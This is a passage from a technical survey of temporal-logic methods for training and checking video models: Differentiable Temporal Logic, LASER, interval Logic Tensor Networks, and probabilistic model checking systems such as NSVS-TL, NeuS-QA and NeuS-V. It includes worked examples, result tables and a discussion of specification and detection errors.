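The results depend on accurate transition probabilities. If the model gives too low a probability to a car starting to brake, it will discount real evidence of braking. The model also captures only the dependence between frames that its scenes include. The glare lasts from frame to frame, so an engineer would have to include it in the scene to account for the errors it causes.

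### Automata for language model output

Programs can also run an automaton while a language model generates text. Each new token, a word or part of a word, updates the automaton's state, and the program blocks any token after which the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state. This enforces the rule but does not make the model plan ahead. If a text must contain a certain word, blocking has no effect until the last place where the word still fits. Manginas and colleagues cite two methods for logical constraints on generated sequences, one by Zhang and colleagues from 2023 and a training loss by Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck from 2024. Both assume that each step produces one symbol from a flat list. Symbolic automata could help where each step has several features, as in a generated trace of a traffic scene, but Manginas and colleagues leave this to future work.

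## Training video models with constraints on events and objects

Most of the experiments so far used sequences of unrelated images. In real video, an event has a beginning and an end, lasts for some time, and involves particular people and objects. An atom such as "the car brakes" has one value per frame, which captures little of this. If its score drops below 0.5 for one frame during a three-second stop, the trace contains two brakings instead of one. A single frame of braking satisfies "eventually", just as a full stop does. If two cars are in view, the atom does not identify which one braked.

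Differentiable Temporal Logic constrains the order of whole actions, LASER adds variables for objects, and Temporal Logic Tensor Networks treat events as time intervals.

### Rules from labelled actions

Temporal action segmentation means labelling every frame of a long video with the action in progress, such as "take cup" or "pour water". *Don't Pour Cereal into Coffee* (Xu, Rawat et al., 2022) introduced Differentiable Temporal Logic (DTL) for this task. The title refers to a network that labelled part of a coffee-making video "pour cereal", confusing cereal with milk because pouring either one involves holding a carton.

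DTL takes its rules from the annotations of the videos. It uses four types of rule about pairs of actions:

| Rule | Pattern in the annotations | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Backward dependency | When A and B both occur, B comes first | (F A ∧ F B) → (¬A W B) |
| Forward cancellation | When A and B both occur, A never follows B | (F A ∧ F B) → (¬A S B) |
| Implication | Every video with A also contains B | F A → F B |
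| Exclusivity | No video contains both A and B | F A → ¬F B |

The last two are the DECLARE patterns "responded existence" and "not co-existence". The operator S is called "since", but here it applies to later frames, so ¬A S B means that A does not occur in the first frame with B or in any frame after it. Xu and colleagues obtained 313 rules for 50Salads, a set of 50 videos of people making salad, and 2,145 for Breakfast, which has 1,712 videos and 47 actions.

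The network gives each action a score in each frame, and a positive score means the action is present. DTL evaluates formulas much as signal temporal logic computes robustness, but with log-sum-exp in place of the minimum and maximum. For ¬A W B, it finds the first frame in which B has a positive score and takes the smoothed minimum of the scores of ¬A up to that frame.

For example, suppose that over three frames "pour water" has the scores 1, −2 and 3, and "take cup" has −2, 4 and −1. The rule is that the cup comes first. With exact minimums and maximums, the steps are:

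1. F water is 3 and F cup is 4, so the "if" part has the value 3.
2. The cup first appears in frame 2. Up to then, ¬water has the values −1 and 2, so ¬water W cup is −1.
3. The implication is the larger of −3 and −1, which is −1. The video violates the rule.

The training loss is the usual task loss plus λ · log(1 + e^(−v)), where v is the formula's value and λ is a weight. Here the logical term is 1.31λ, and minimizing it lowers the score for water in frame 1. The cup affects the value of ¬water W cup only through the number of the frame in which it first appears, which has no gradient. Training with this rule can therefore suppress the premature water but cannot train the network to detect a cup that it missed earlier. The implication rule F water → F cup can, because its value rises with the best cup score.

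Xu and colleagues observed the same division in trained networks. For each rule, they took one small gradient step and recorded which scores changed. Implications mostly raised scores, while the other three types mostly lowered them.

DTL joins all the rules with "and", so log-sum-exp lowers the formula's value for a large set of rules, just as it does for a long video. If all 2,145 Breakfast rules hold by the same margin, log-sum-exp lowers the value by about 7.7/β, where β is the sharpness.

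### Gains from Differentiable Temporal Logic

Xu and colleagues trained three networks with and without the rules: a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (MS-TCN) and a Transformer (ASFormer). The edit score compares the predicted order of actions with the true order, and higher is better. F1@50 counts a predicted segment as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with a true one, with a threshold of 50%. Each cell gives the result without and with DTL:

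| Dataset | Network | Edit score | F1@50 | Frame accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50Salads | GRU | 55.2 → 62.1 | 53.4 → 58.9 | 79.0 → 80.3 |
| | MS-TCN | 69.5 → 70.5 | 64.5 → 67.6 | 80.0 → 81.5 |
| | ASFormer | 76.9 → 80.5 | 73.9 → 78.5 | 84.2 → 86.9 |
| Breakfast | GRU | 56.8 → 58.4 | 38.4 → 40.7 | 70.0 → 70.3 |
| | MS-TCN | 71.2 → 71.6 | 52.3 → 54.4 | 71.3 → 72.3 |
| | ASFormer | 76.2 → 77.7 | 60.5 → 62.9 | 75.0 → 75.8 |

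Every average improved, including F1 at two looser thresholds. Frame accuracy rose least, probably because the rules concern the order of segments and most frames were already correct. The evidence is stronger for 50Salads than for Breakfast, with 12 of 15 gains exceeding their stated uncertainty on 50Salads and only three on Breakfast. The largest gain for ASFormer depends partly on the baseline, since the original ASFormer paper reported an edit score of 79.6 on 50Salads, only 0.9 below the result with DTL.

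Adding more rules did not always help. On 50Salads, forward cancellation alone raised the GRU's F1@50 by 6.3 points, while all the rules together raised it by 5.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the growing error of the smoothed operators. Implications alone lowered F1@50 by 1.2 points, perhaps because nearly every salad video contains nearly every action, so these rules add little information.

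### Later work on action segmentation

Later methods have used similar regularities without a temporal formula in the loss. *Diffusion Action Segmentation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to recover the correct action labels from noisy ones. During training, they sometimes hide all the visual features, so the network must rely on the video's length and each frame's position. At other times they hide the features near the boundaries between actions, so the network must use the surrounding actions. They report results equal to or better than those of the best earlier methods on three datasets.

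*Long-Tail Temporal Action Segmentation with Group-wise Temporal Logit Adjustment* (2024) uses the order of actions to help with rare ones. For "add teabag", its algorithm finds that "take cup" comes before and that "pour sugar", "spoon sugar" and "stir tea" come after. These limits determine where in the video the method adjusts the scores for a rare action. The algorithm puts an action in the "before" set if it came before "add teabag" at least once in the training videos and never after it, which doesn't prove that the order is required.

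*Improving Temporal Action Segmentation via Constraint-Aware Decoding* (Ee, Roy and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained network unchanged and applies rules about the order and duration of actions to its output. The rules come from the annotations and specify which actions can start or end a video, which actions can directly follow which, and the shortest and longest duration of each action as a share of the video. A modified Viterbi algorithm, which builds the best label sequence frame by frame, excludes sequences that break these rules. The algorithm stores only one segment length for each action and frame, so it can discard a path that would later have become the best.

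With ASFormer on Breakfast, this raised the edit score from 72.8 to 77.9 and frame accuracy from 72.4% to 74.6%. On 50Salads, the edit score rose from 75.7 to 78.6, but accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.9%. KARI, a 2023 method that parses videos with a grammar of actions, had edit scores of 78.3 on Breakfast and 76.4 on 50Salads. On 20 Breakfast videos, it averaged 148.9 seconds, compared with 2.81 seconds for the new method. Ee and colleagues did not test DTL, and their ASFormer baseline on Breakfast was 3.4 points below Xu and colleagues' baseline, so the two sets of results do not show whether DTL or the new method is better.

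Duration limits let the decoder reject a one-frame action for being too short, which DTL cannot do. But the decoder's order rules cover only neighbouring actions. To enforce a rule such as "take the cup at some point before pouring the water", it would have to track whether the cup had already been taken. Each extra rule of this kind could double the number of states, as with the automata for several braking rules.

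### Scene graphs from captions

DTL's rules cover actions but not the objects involved, so "take cup" and "pour water" can satisfy the ordering rule even if the water goes into a different cup. The ICLR 2025 version of *LASER* adds objects and learns about them from captions, which take much less work to produce than frame labels. It trains a network to produce a scene graph, a list of the objects in each frame with their properties and relations. Each entry has a probability, such as 0.92 for "hand h pushes box b in frame 10".

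Its specification language extends LTLf with relations and variables. "A hand continues to touch the box until it drops" becomes

∃h ∃b: touch(h, b) U drop(b)

The variable b ensures that the hand touches the same box that later drops. All the quantifiers are "there is" quantifiers at the front of the formula, so the language cannot express that every pedestrian who steps onto the crossing reaches the far pavement.

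GPT-4 converts each caption into a list of events. For each event, it lists relations and guesses the position and duration as fractions of the video. The prompt includes three worked examples. A program then turns the list into a formula. On OpenPVSG, a dataset of everyday videos, only 0.78% of captions failed to produce an executable formula.

An executable formula can still be wrong. One example in the prompt has the caption "The young boy receives another gift and sits on the floor". Its formula for the first event is holding(B, D), where B is the gift and D has no name. The boy is A, so the formula should probably be holding(A, B).

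*LASER* compares the scene graph with the formula using Scallop, a differentiable reasoning system. As in DeepProbLog, the goal is to compute the formula's probability, but Scallop saves time by keeping only the k most probable ways to prove the formula, which can lower the result considerably. For example, if an event has probability 0.1 in each of 12 frames, the probability that it happens at some point is 0.72, but Scallop computes 0.27 with k = 3.

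### The three losses in LASER

Training a network only to give the caption's formula a high probability works poorly, because the network can do this by predicting that everything is true. LASER combines three losses that make this shortcut harder.

The contrastive loss compares each video with the formulas of other videos in the same training batch. The target is 1 for the video's own formula and 0 for any different one. The mismatched pairs penalise a network that accepts every formula, but they can also penalise a correct answer, since another video's formula may be true of this one.

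The temporal loss uses GPT-4's guesses about timing. If an event should be at position l and have duration d, the probability of its atoms at position s is multiplied by

max(0, 1 − 2·|s − l|/d)

All three numbers are fractions of the video's length. In the gift example, the first event has position 0 and duration 1/2. A frame 10% of the way through the video has weight 0.6, and all frames after the first quarter have weight 0. If the boy receives the gift halfway through, the frame showing this cannot help satisfy the formula.

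The semantic loss penalises contradictions between the network's own outputs, using rules that hold for every video. For example, an object cannot be open and closed at once, and an object that cannot bend cannot be deformed.

The researchers removed these losses one at a time on 20BN, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects. The F1 score was 0.77 with all three losses, 0.31 or 0.58 with two, depending on which two, and 0.31 with one. With only the temporal loss, the network assigned probability 1.00 both to an object being on the left and to its being on the right. The contrastive loss made the correct side more probable, and the semantic loss brought the sum of the two probabilities closer to one.

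### Results on real and synthetic video

On OpenPVSG, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a network already trained to match images with text. They compared it with eight systems trained on full scene-graph labels:

| Task | CLIP before | CLIP after LASER | Best fully supervised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object name as first guess | 16.3% | 27.8% | 15.1% |
| Correct relation as first guess | 2.0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
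| Correct relation among first five | 6.7% | 42.1% | 20.3% |
| Correct relation among first ten | 9.9% | 54.0% | 23.4% |

The improvement over the original CLIP is the best evidence for the method. The comparison with the supervised systems is less fair, because CLIP was already better than all of them at naming objects before any training on captions. It was also given the correct positions of the objects, while the other systems had to find them. In a separate test on the Action Genome dataset, a supervised system trained on that dataset identified 41.0% of relations with its first guess. The best LASER network, trained on other videos, identified 24.1%.

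The 20BN experiment compared specifications written by experts with ones GPT-4 wrote from short descriptions of the actions. The experts had already described each of the 172 actions by the conditions before and after it. *LASER* achieved an F1 score of 0.77 and an accuracy of 91% with the expert specifications, and 0.73 and 83% with GPT-4's. An earlier method, GPA, scored 0.74 and 76% with the expert specifications.

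The third dataset, MUGEN, contains 3.2-second clips from a platform game with six actions. A simple parser was enough to turn its captions into formulas such as "walk until jump until collect". With 5,000 training clips, the network trained on these formulas reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the same network trained on action labels. With 100 clips, training on labels gave higher accuracy, at 52.0% compared with 46.0%.

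The researchers list video length, the number of objects and caption quality as the method's main limits. On OpenPVSG, they used at most 12 frames from each video and kept only the ten largest objects.

### Events as fuzzy intervals

DTL and LASER still build events from atoms that have a value in each frame. James Allen's 1983 logic instead uses time intervals as its basic objects and connects them with relations such as "before", "meets", "overlaps" and "during". *Interval Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, Apriceno and colleagues, 2023) made these relations differentiable by adding them to Logic Tensor Networks.

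Each event has a degree of truth for whether it happened and a fuzzy interval for when it happened. The interval is a trapezoid (a, b, c, d) with a ≤ b ≤ c ≤ d. Membership is 0 before a, rises linearly to 1 at b, stays at 1 until c, and falls linearly to 0 at d. Gradual beginnings and endings are useful for events such as snowfall, which have no exact first moment. The duration is the area of the trapezoid, ((c − b) + (d − a))/2.

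The relations compare areas. "A in B" is the share of A's area that lies inside B:

A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The time before B is another interval, with full membership up to B's a and falling to 0 at B's b. "A before B" is the degree to which A is in that interval. "A meets B" compares a small interval around the end of A with one around the start of B.

Suppose that the car brakes during A = (0, 1, 4, 5) and a pedestrian crosses during B = (3, 5, 8, 10), both in seconds. To find how far A is before B:

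1. The duration of A is ((4 − 1) + (5 − 0))/2 = 4.
2. The interval before B has membership 1 until second 3 and falls to 0 at second 5.
3. The area that A shares with this interval is 0.5 from second 0 to 1, 2 from 1 to 3, 0.75 from 3 to 4, and 0.25 from 4 to 5, which makes 3.5.
4. The degree of "A before B" is 3.5/4 = 0.875.

The reverse relation, "B before A", has degree 0, because B begins only after the time before A has ended.

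If two intervals do not overlap, or one lies inside the other, a small shift leaves the value of "in" at 0 or 1, so the gradient is zero. Badreddine and colleagues therefore use the exact value in the forward calculation but take the gradient from a smoothed function. Training then continues to move intervals that already satisfy the rules. They found that this sometimes made the results worse, so they had to stop training early.

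The experiments were four synthetic tasks, with no video or other input data, in which gradient descent adjusted intervals or a point in time to satisfy a few constraints. They show that gradients can pass through the relations, but not that a network can learn to find events in a recording.

### Events that set the span of "until"

An interval relation does not capture what happens inside an event such as a pass. In football, a kick can come before a teammate's reception even if an opponent controls the ball in between. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds frame-by-frame values to the interval version. It distinguishes states, such as having the ball, from events, such as a pass. A state that holds over an interval also holds over every part of it, whereas no part of a pass is a pass. The paper gives states a degree of truth in every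 frame and represents events as trapezoids.

The value of a pass combines three conditions by a t-norm: the two players belong to the same team, the kick comes before the reception, and no opponent gains control until the teammate does. The "until" in the third condition applies only from the start of the kick to the end of the reception. Suppose that the kick starts in frame 4, the reception ends in frame 7, and the network produces these values:

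| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate gains control | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Opponent gains control | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the Product t-norm, "until" is computed by multiplying the teammate's value in each possible frame of reception by the lowest value of "no opponent gains control" in the earlier frames, then taking the largest product. Over all seven frames, the result is only 0.1, because an opponent had the ball in frame 2, before the kick. Over frames 4 to 7, it is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

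If an interception by an opponent has value 0.9 in frame 5, the result for frames 4 to 7 falls to 0.1, even though the kick still comes before the reception. But the check depends on locating the kick correctly. If the network places the start of the kick in frame 6, the interception falls outside the span and the result returns to 0.72.

LTLf can also start "until" at the kick, with F(kick ∧ (¬opponent U teammate)). Mota and colleagues accept that the interval layer adds no expressive power in principle. They expect it to make such rules easier to learn and to reduce computation, since the program checks "until" only inside the relevant spans. The reduction may be small, because the backward recursion for "until" already takes one pass through the video and the perception module must still process every frame.

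Mota and colleagues support Temporal Logic Tensor Networks with controlled synthetic examples, including a step-by-step account of the pass. They report no accuracy on real video and no running times, and leave the experiments to a companion paper. A good test would train the same perception module on football video with no logic, with frame-by-frame rules, with interval relations, and with both. The test matches should include many interceptions, which interval relations alone would miss. Replacing the learned spans with fixed windows around each kick would show whether learning the spans matters.

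### Who writes the specification, and what errors do

The three systems differ in where the specification comes from and what its variables stand for:

| | Differentiable Temporal Logic | LASER | Temporal Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the specification | A program, from labelled videos | GPT-4, from each caption, or an expert | An expert in the subject |
| Quantifiers | None; the atoms are types of action | "There is", over objects | "For all" and "there is", over objects and events |
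| Scope of one specification | All videos | One video or one type of action | All videos |

A rule that DTL takes from the annotations never conflicts with them, so a false rule goes unnoticed during training and causes harm only when a new video contains an unusual order. If two actions are equally likely to occur in either order and appear together in five videos, the chance that they occur in the same order all five times is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. The 47 Breakfast actions form 1,081 pairs, so some accidental rules are likely unless the program requires a minimum number of joint occurrences. With DTL, strong visual evidence can still outweigh such a rule, but the decoder of Ee and colleagues excludes any direct transition that the annotations lack. They warn that the decoder can be too restrictive when the training data are sparse or noisy.

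LASER has no frame labels that could be used to detect a wrong formula. Isolated errors may partly cancel out over thousands of captions, but the network will learn any mistake that GPT-4 makes repeatedly. The drop from 91% to 83% accuracy on 20BN gives some idea of how much these errors hurt performance, although those descriptions were short and the prompt listed the permitted relations.

An expert's rule applies to every video, so a single mistake in it can affect all of training. Badreddine and colleagues give an example rule, with quantifiers over events, that is meant to require someone to prepare an agenda before every meeting. However, their formula requires "x before y", where x is the meeting and y is the preparation, so it places the preparation after the meeting. A network trained only to satisfy this formula would learn the wrong order, yet the formula would still reach a high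 degree of truth. Evaluating the formula on one correctly labelled example before training would reveal the mistake.

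## Checking a recorded video against a temporal formula

An engineer can check a recorded video against a temporal formula without training anything. A language model turns a request in English into atoms and a formula. An existing detector or vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) scores the atoms in each frame. From these scores, a probabilistic model checker computes the probability that the formula holds. LASER also gets formulas from a language model, but it uses them to train a network.

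Yang, Gaglione and colleagues (2023) described an early version of the method in *Specification-Driven Video Search via Foundation Models and Formal Verification*. They and most of the researchers behind the later systems worked at the University of Texas at Austin, so much of the evidence comes from one group.

### From a request to a probability

Suppose someone wants to find all clips in which, whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car brakes then or later. The search has five steps:

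1. The language model lists the atoms, a and b, and writes the formula G(a → F b).
2. For each atom and each frame, the program asks the vision-language model a yes/no question, such as "Is there a pedestrian on the crossing?" The probability of the answer "yes" is the raw score. Some systems use an object detector's confidence instead.
3. A calibration function, fitted to labelled images, converts each raw score into a probability that the atom is true. Suppose the results are those of the running example, a = (0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and b = (0.1, 0.3, 0.7).
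4. The program builds a Markov chain with one state per frame for every combination of true and false atoms. In frame 1, the four states have probabilities 0.72 (only a), 0.18 (neither), 0.08 (both) and 0.02 (only b). Each state leads to all four states of the next frame.
5. The model checker, usually Storm, adds up the probabilities of all paths that satisfy the formula. Here the total is 0.814. Yang and colleagues accept a clip if the result exceeds 0.5, so this clip joins the search results.

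The answer is the same as DeepProbLog's and NeSyA's because the probability of entering a state in the chain depends only on the new frame's scores, which makes the frames independent. The papers call the chain a "video automaton". It describes the video, whereas NeSyA's automaton describes the formula. The number of states per frame doubles with each extra atom.

Yang and colleagues used this method to search for college videos that never show a face. One video with visible faces satisfied the formula G ¬face with probability 0.7%, so the search excluded it. They also tested the method on HMDB-51, a set of short clips of people, with rules such as "never reveal gender". At the 0.5 threshold, precision was about 90% and recall was over 80%. On ten-frame clips from the driving dataset nuScenes, precision was about 95% and recall was also above 80%. The method handled only static scenes, because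 the detector examined one image at a time.

### Finding scenes with NSVS-TL

*Towards Neuro-Symbolic Video Understanding* (Choi, Goel and colleagues, 2024) developed the method into NSVS-TL, which returns individual scenes from a long video. NSVS-TL goes through the frames in order and adds a frame to the chain only if the detector finds something relevant in it. Once the chain satisfies the formula, the system saves its frames as a scene and starts a new chain.

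The researchers made test videos by joining unrelated photographs, and they also labelled driving recordings from Waymo and nuScenes. The table gives the F1 score for finding the right frames in the driving recordings with three of the detectors:

| Detector | Waymo, A U B | Waymo, (A ∧ B) U C | nuScenes, A U B | nuScenes, (A ∧ B) U C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
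| YOLOv8x | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The logic is the same in every row, so the detector alone accounts for the differences.

To test the logic itself, Choi and colleagues gave the detector's labels to GPT models and asked them to find the matching frames. The GPT models did reasonably well on queries about a single event, but NSVS-TL did better on combinations of events. On the driving recordings, its F1 score was 9% to 15% higher than GPT-4's. They then lengthened the gap between A starting and B arriving. GPT-4's performance fell sharply in videos of 1,000 seconds or more, while NSVS-TL's stayed steady up to 2,400 seconds. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current language model might do much better.

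### Answering questions with NeuS-QA

A viewer of an hour-long travel video might ask, "After the man boarded the plane and sat down, what did he grab?" If a vision-language model receives 32 frames spread evenly over the hour, those frames may miss the moment. *NeuS-QA* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, 2025) uses temporal logic to find the relevant segment first. A language model writes a formula for the events in the question, and a vision-language model, InternVL2-8B, scores the atoms at three frames a second. The chain grows until the probability that it satisfies the formula passes a threshold. The system then extends the segment to allow for words such as "before" and "after", and a second vision-language model answers the question from 32 frames of that segment.

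Shah and colleagues tested this on the questions about order in LongVideoBench, whose videos last up to an hour:

| Answering model | Whole video | With NeuS-QA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 50.4% | 60.1% |
| Aria | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 53.1% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 58.3% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 228 questions, so the gains are 13 to 22 questions per model. With GPT-4o, cutting the video to the chosen segment corrected 18.4% of the answers but turned another 9.7% from right to wrong. On CinePile, a set of questions about film scenes, accuracy with Qwen2.5-VL rose only from 50.7% to 53.7%.

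The researchers also tried a version without atoms or a formula, in which a vision-language model judged directly whether each segment was relevant. Its accuracy was 40.1%, lower than with the whole video. Breaking the question into parts therefore helps a lot, but this version lacks both the atoms and the temporal operators, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the operators.

### Faster answers with RT-NeuS

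NeuS-QA needs a separate call to the vision-language model for every atom in every window of frames. Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *RT-NeuS*, measured an average of 550 seconds per question, up to 130 times as long as giving the video directly to the answering model. They made three changes, and the table shows the effect of adding each in turn:

| Version | Model calls | Time | Accuracy |
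|---|---|---|---|
| NeuS-QA | 1,206 | 549.8 s | 61.9% |
| All atoms in one call per window | 268 | 151.6 s | 61.2% |
| Fewer windows | 56 | 43.5 s | 60.2% |
| Shorter segments for the answering model | 56 | 41.7 s | 67.1% |

The first change processes the images once and reuses the result for all atoms. The second uses CLIP, a network that needs much less compute, to discard frames that resemble none of the atoms and to skip near-duplicates. The third removes the parts of the chosen segment in which no atom was detected.

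Only the third change improved accuracy, by giving the answering model less irrelevant video. Suppose 10 frames in a 1,000-frame segment contain the evidence. Under the approximation Liang and colleagues use, a sample of 32 frames has a 27% chance of including at least one of them. If the system cuts the segment to 100 frames and keeps those 10, the chance rises to 97%.

For hour-long videos, the average time fell from 936 to 64 seconds. RT-NeuS is still about ten times slower than the answering model alone, and it works on finished recordings, so it cannot yet monitor live video.

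These tests also provide a second measurement of NeuS-QA, on what appears to be a larger set of 307 questions. NeuS-QA raised accuracy by 5.9 points with Qwen2.5-VL and by 2.3 points with InternVL2.5-8B. Both gains are well below the almost ten points that Shah and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-VL. The benefit therefore depends considerably on the questions and the answering model.

### Scoring generated videos

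The same method can measure whether a generated video follows its prompt. *Neuro-Symbolic Evaluation of Text-to-Video Models using Formal Verification* (Sharan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called NeuS-V. NeuS-V turns each prompt into four formulas, which cover the objects, their positions, their actions and the prompt as a whole. It computes a probability for each formula, converts each probability into a score and averages the scores.

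To compare NeuS-V with human judgement, the researchers generated videos from 160 prompts with each of four models, and 20 people rated how well the videos matched the prompts. The correlation between NeuS-V and the ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the model. It varied more for complicated prompts, ranging from −0.01 to 0.78 for those with three logical or temporal operators, although there were only 20 of these.

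In a separate test on real videos, NeuS-V gave correct captions an average score of 0.82 and mismatched ones 0.30. VBench, a widely used set of measures for generated video, gave them 0.78 and 0.40. Recognizing that a caption belongs to another video is easier than noticing that two events occur in the wrong order.

*We'll Fix it in Post* (2025) uses the same probability to improve videos after generation. Liang and colleagues report a 40% gain in quality.

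In *FVScore*, Do, Le and colleagues (2026) found that NeuS-V correlates only weakly with human ratings on public benchmarks. They attribute this to NeuS-V multiplying probabilities over the frames, which lowers the scores of longer videos. Their system, FVScore, checks each requirement separately. For "always", it takes the average score over the frames, and for "eventually", the highest. They report correlations with human ratings of how well a video matches its prompt that are up to 17% higher than those of earlier methods.

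As in Logic Tensor Networks, because the scores are averaged, a single clear violation in a long video barely lowers the score for "always". This may suit viewers who overlook a brief fault, but it does not suit a safety rule.

### What the probability measures

The 0.814 in the running example is the probability that a sequence of labels satisfies the formula if the program draws each label independently with the detector's calibrated probability. It is the probability that the car obeyed the rule only if those calibrated probabilities are right, the labels are independent, and the formula expresses the rule correctly.

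The independence assumption matters within a frame as well as between frames. In an example by Sharan and colleagues, "cyclist turns" has probability 0.8 and "cyclist avoids obstacle" has probability 0.9. Their chain multiplies these to get a probability of 0.72 that both occur. But the events are not independent, because the cyclist turns to avoid the obstacle. The true probability could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8, depending on how closely the events are linked.

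The probability also does not account for events that the atoms do not name. If the car hits the pedestrian and then brakes, G(a → F b) is still true. Sharan and colleagues acknowledge that NeuS-V cannot penalise unwanted content in a generated video. FVScore addresses this by using a language model to generate requirements that the prompt leaves out, such as that objects must not vanish without cause. It can still miss any fault that the generated requirements do not cover.

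NeuS-V's final score is even further from being the probability that the video matches the prompt. Before averaging, the system replaces each probability with its percentile among the results for many generated videos. A value of 0.7 then means roughly that the video did at least as well as 70% of those videos, all of which could be poor.

### Formulas that do not match the request

GPT-4 translated "yield to pedestrians" for Yang and colleagues as G(pedestrian → brake). This is the single-frame rule, which is too strict.

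A more common error affects the order of events. For the prompt "The sun shining until the clouds gather, and then rain begins to fall", NeuS-V uses

(sun U clouds) ∧ F rain

Here F starts from the first frame, so the formula also accepts rain that falls before the clouds gather. The correct version is sun U (clouds ∧ F rain). The same error appears in Sharan and colleagues' other examples of prompts with "until" and "and then", although NeuS-V is meant to test this kind of order.

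Some formulas contain atoms unrelated to the prompt. For "A dog barking until someone throws a ball", the formula about positions requires a clock on a mantelpiece above a fireplace, so a perfect video of the dog would fail it.

The published examples for question answering have similar faults. One question for NeuS-QA concerns a woman who pours hot water over granola, spoons yogurt into the bowl and then adds a topping. The formula is (pours ∧ spoons) ∧ F topping, which requires the first two actions to happen together in the first frame, but in the accompanying pictures they happen 20 frames apart. The formula F(pours ∧ F(spoons ∧ F topping)) follows the order of the actions.

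Liang and colleagues give the formula (F p₁ ∧ F p₂) U p₃ for a video of a man who finds branches (p₁), strips their bark (p₂) and uses them (p₃). The formula is true whenever p₃ holds in the first frame, even if the man never finds or strips any branches.

These individual examples do not establish an error rate. The accuracies of NeuS-QA and RT-NeuS are for the whole process, so they do not separate wrong formulas from wrong detections. Sharan and colleagues try to reduce translation errors with software that selects the most helpful worked examples for the language model's instructions. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* (2026) adds a second model that scores each formula for missing objects and wrong order and returns comments. The first model tries again until the score is high enough, but both models may make the same mistake. Testing the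 formula on a few short traces written by hand would expose all the errors above.

### Wrong and overconfident detections

Yang and colleagues calibrated their detector on ImageNet photographs. They grouped its detections by confidence, measured the share that were correct in each group, and fitted the curve

1/(1 + e^(−50(x − 0.56)))

where x is the raw score. This curve is extremely steep. All six probabilities in the running example, from 0.1 to 0.8, correspond to raw scores between 0.516 and 0.588. A small shift in the detector's scores on dark or blurred video could therefore reverse the result. Yang and colleagues assume that the detector performs the same on new data as on the photographs.

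Even a detector that behaves consistently can be badly calibrated for a video in which the object is rarer. If half the validation images contain a pedestrian and a given score corresponds to a 50% chance of one, the same score corresponds to only a 10% chance in a video where pedestrians appear in a tenth of the frames. Sharan and colleagues calibrated their models on 40,000 pairs of images and captions, using captions from other images as negative examples. Most of these captions are obviously wrong for the image, whereas a generated video may be wrong only in a detail.

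Yang and colleagues keep the chain small by rounding probabilities to 0 for raw scores up to 0.38 and to 1 for scores of 0.64 or more. Rounding also stops small uncertainties from accumulating over hundreds of frames, but it makes some mistakes irreversible. If every frame of braking scores 0.35, F b has probability exactly 0. Shah and colleagues likewise report that one missed event can make the whole formula fail, most often when the event is brief, subtle or partly hidden.

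The choice of model also has a large effect. When Shah and colleagues scored the atoms with Qwen2.5-VL instead of InternVL2-8B, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 58.3% to 52.6%. In NeuS-V, the correlation with human ratings was between 0.29 and 0.51 with InternVL2-8B, but only between −0.02 and 0.16 with a Llama model. The Llama model remained overconfident even after calibration.

Giving a detector several frames at once helps it recognize actions that a single image cannot show. Choi and colleagues give the example of a man falling from a horse, which NSVS-TL cannot reliably distinguish from a man on a horse. NeuS-V's detector receives three frames at a time, which raised its correlations to between 0.48 and 0.62.

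### Frames that the system leaves out

Yang and colleagues sampled driving videos at one frame a second. At that rate, an event that lasts a fifth of a second has a 20% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. RT-NeuS can also miss events because it treats every frame that CLIP discards as containing none of the atoms. Liang and colleagues set the filter to keep doubtful frames, since later steps cannot recover a discarded one. Skipped near-duplicates take their labels from the last kept frame. CLIP can miss small changes in posture or contact, so the system also examines two frames on either side of each kept frame. Together, the filter and the one-call change lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

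Leaving out frames can also change what the formula means. NSVS-TL drops frames without relevant content, so "A until B" can hold in the chain even if A disappeared for a minute before B. According to NeuS-QA, its chain also excludes any frame that would contradict the formula. This is reasonable for finding one sequence of matching events, but when checking a safety rule, the excluded frame may be the violation.

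Stopping early causes a similar problem. If the crossing is empty in the first frame, G(a → F b) is very likely to hold for that frame alone, so a system that stops at a probability threshold would finish before any pedestrian appears. To check a rule with "always", the program has to build the chain from the whole recording before computing the probability.

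## What a satisfied specification shows about a network

Suppose an engineer trains a network with the braking rule, G(a → F b), finds that the formula is true on nearly every test video, and concludes that the car brakes for pedestrians. That conclusion is justified only if the test videos represent everything the network will encounter, the atoms mean what their names suggest, the formula is true for the intended reason, and the program computes the loss correctly. The network can score well on the test videos even if any of these conditions fails.

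### Low loss and satisfaction on all inputs

A high test score supports a statistical claim. If 300 videos drawn at random from one source all satisfy the formula, the violation rate for that source is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The result does not cover videos from a different city or camera, or videos altered to mislead the network.

A penalty also competes with the rest of the training loss. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, trained a network to imitate a path of 100 points while satisfying an LTLf formula. The loss was the imitation error plus the formula's loss, with equal weight. When the formula required the path to stay out of a disc of radius 0.1, the imitation error rose from 0.0587 to 0.0681, and the formula's loss ended at 0.0263 instead of 0. The researchers note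 that slight violations can occur because the two terms conflict.

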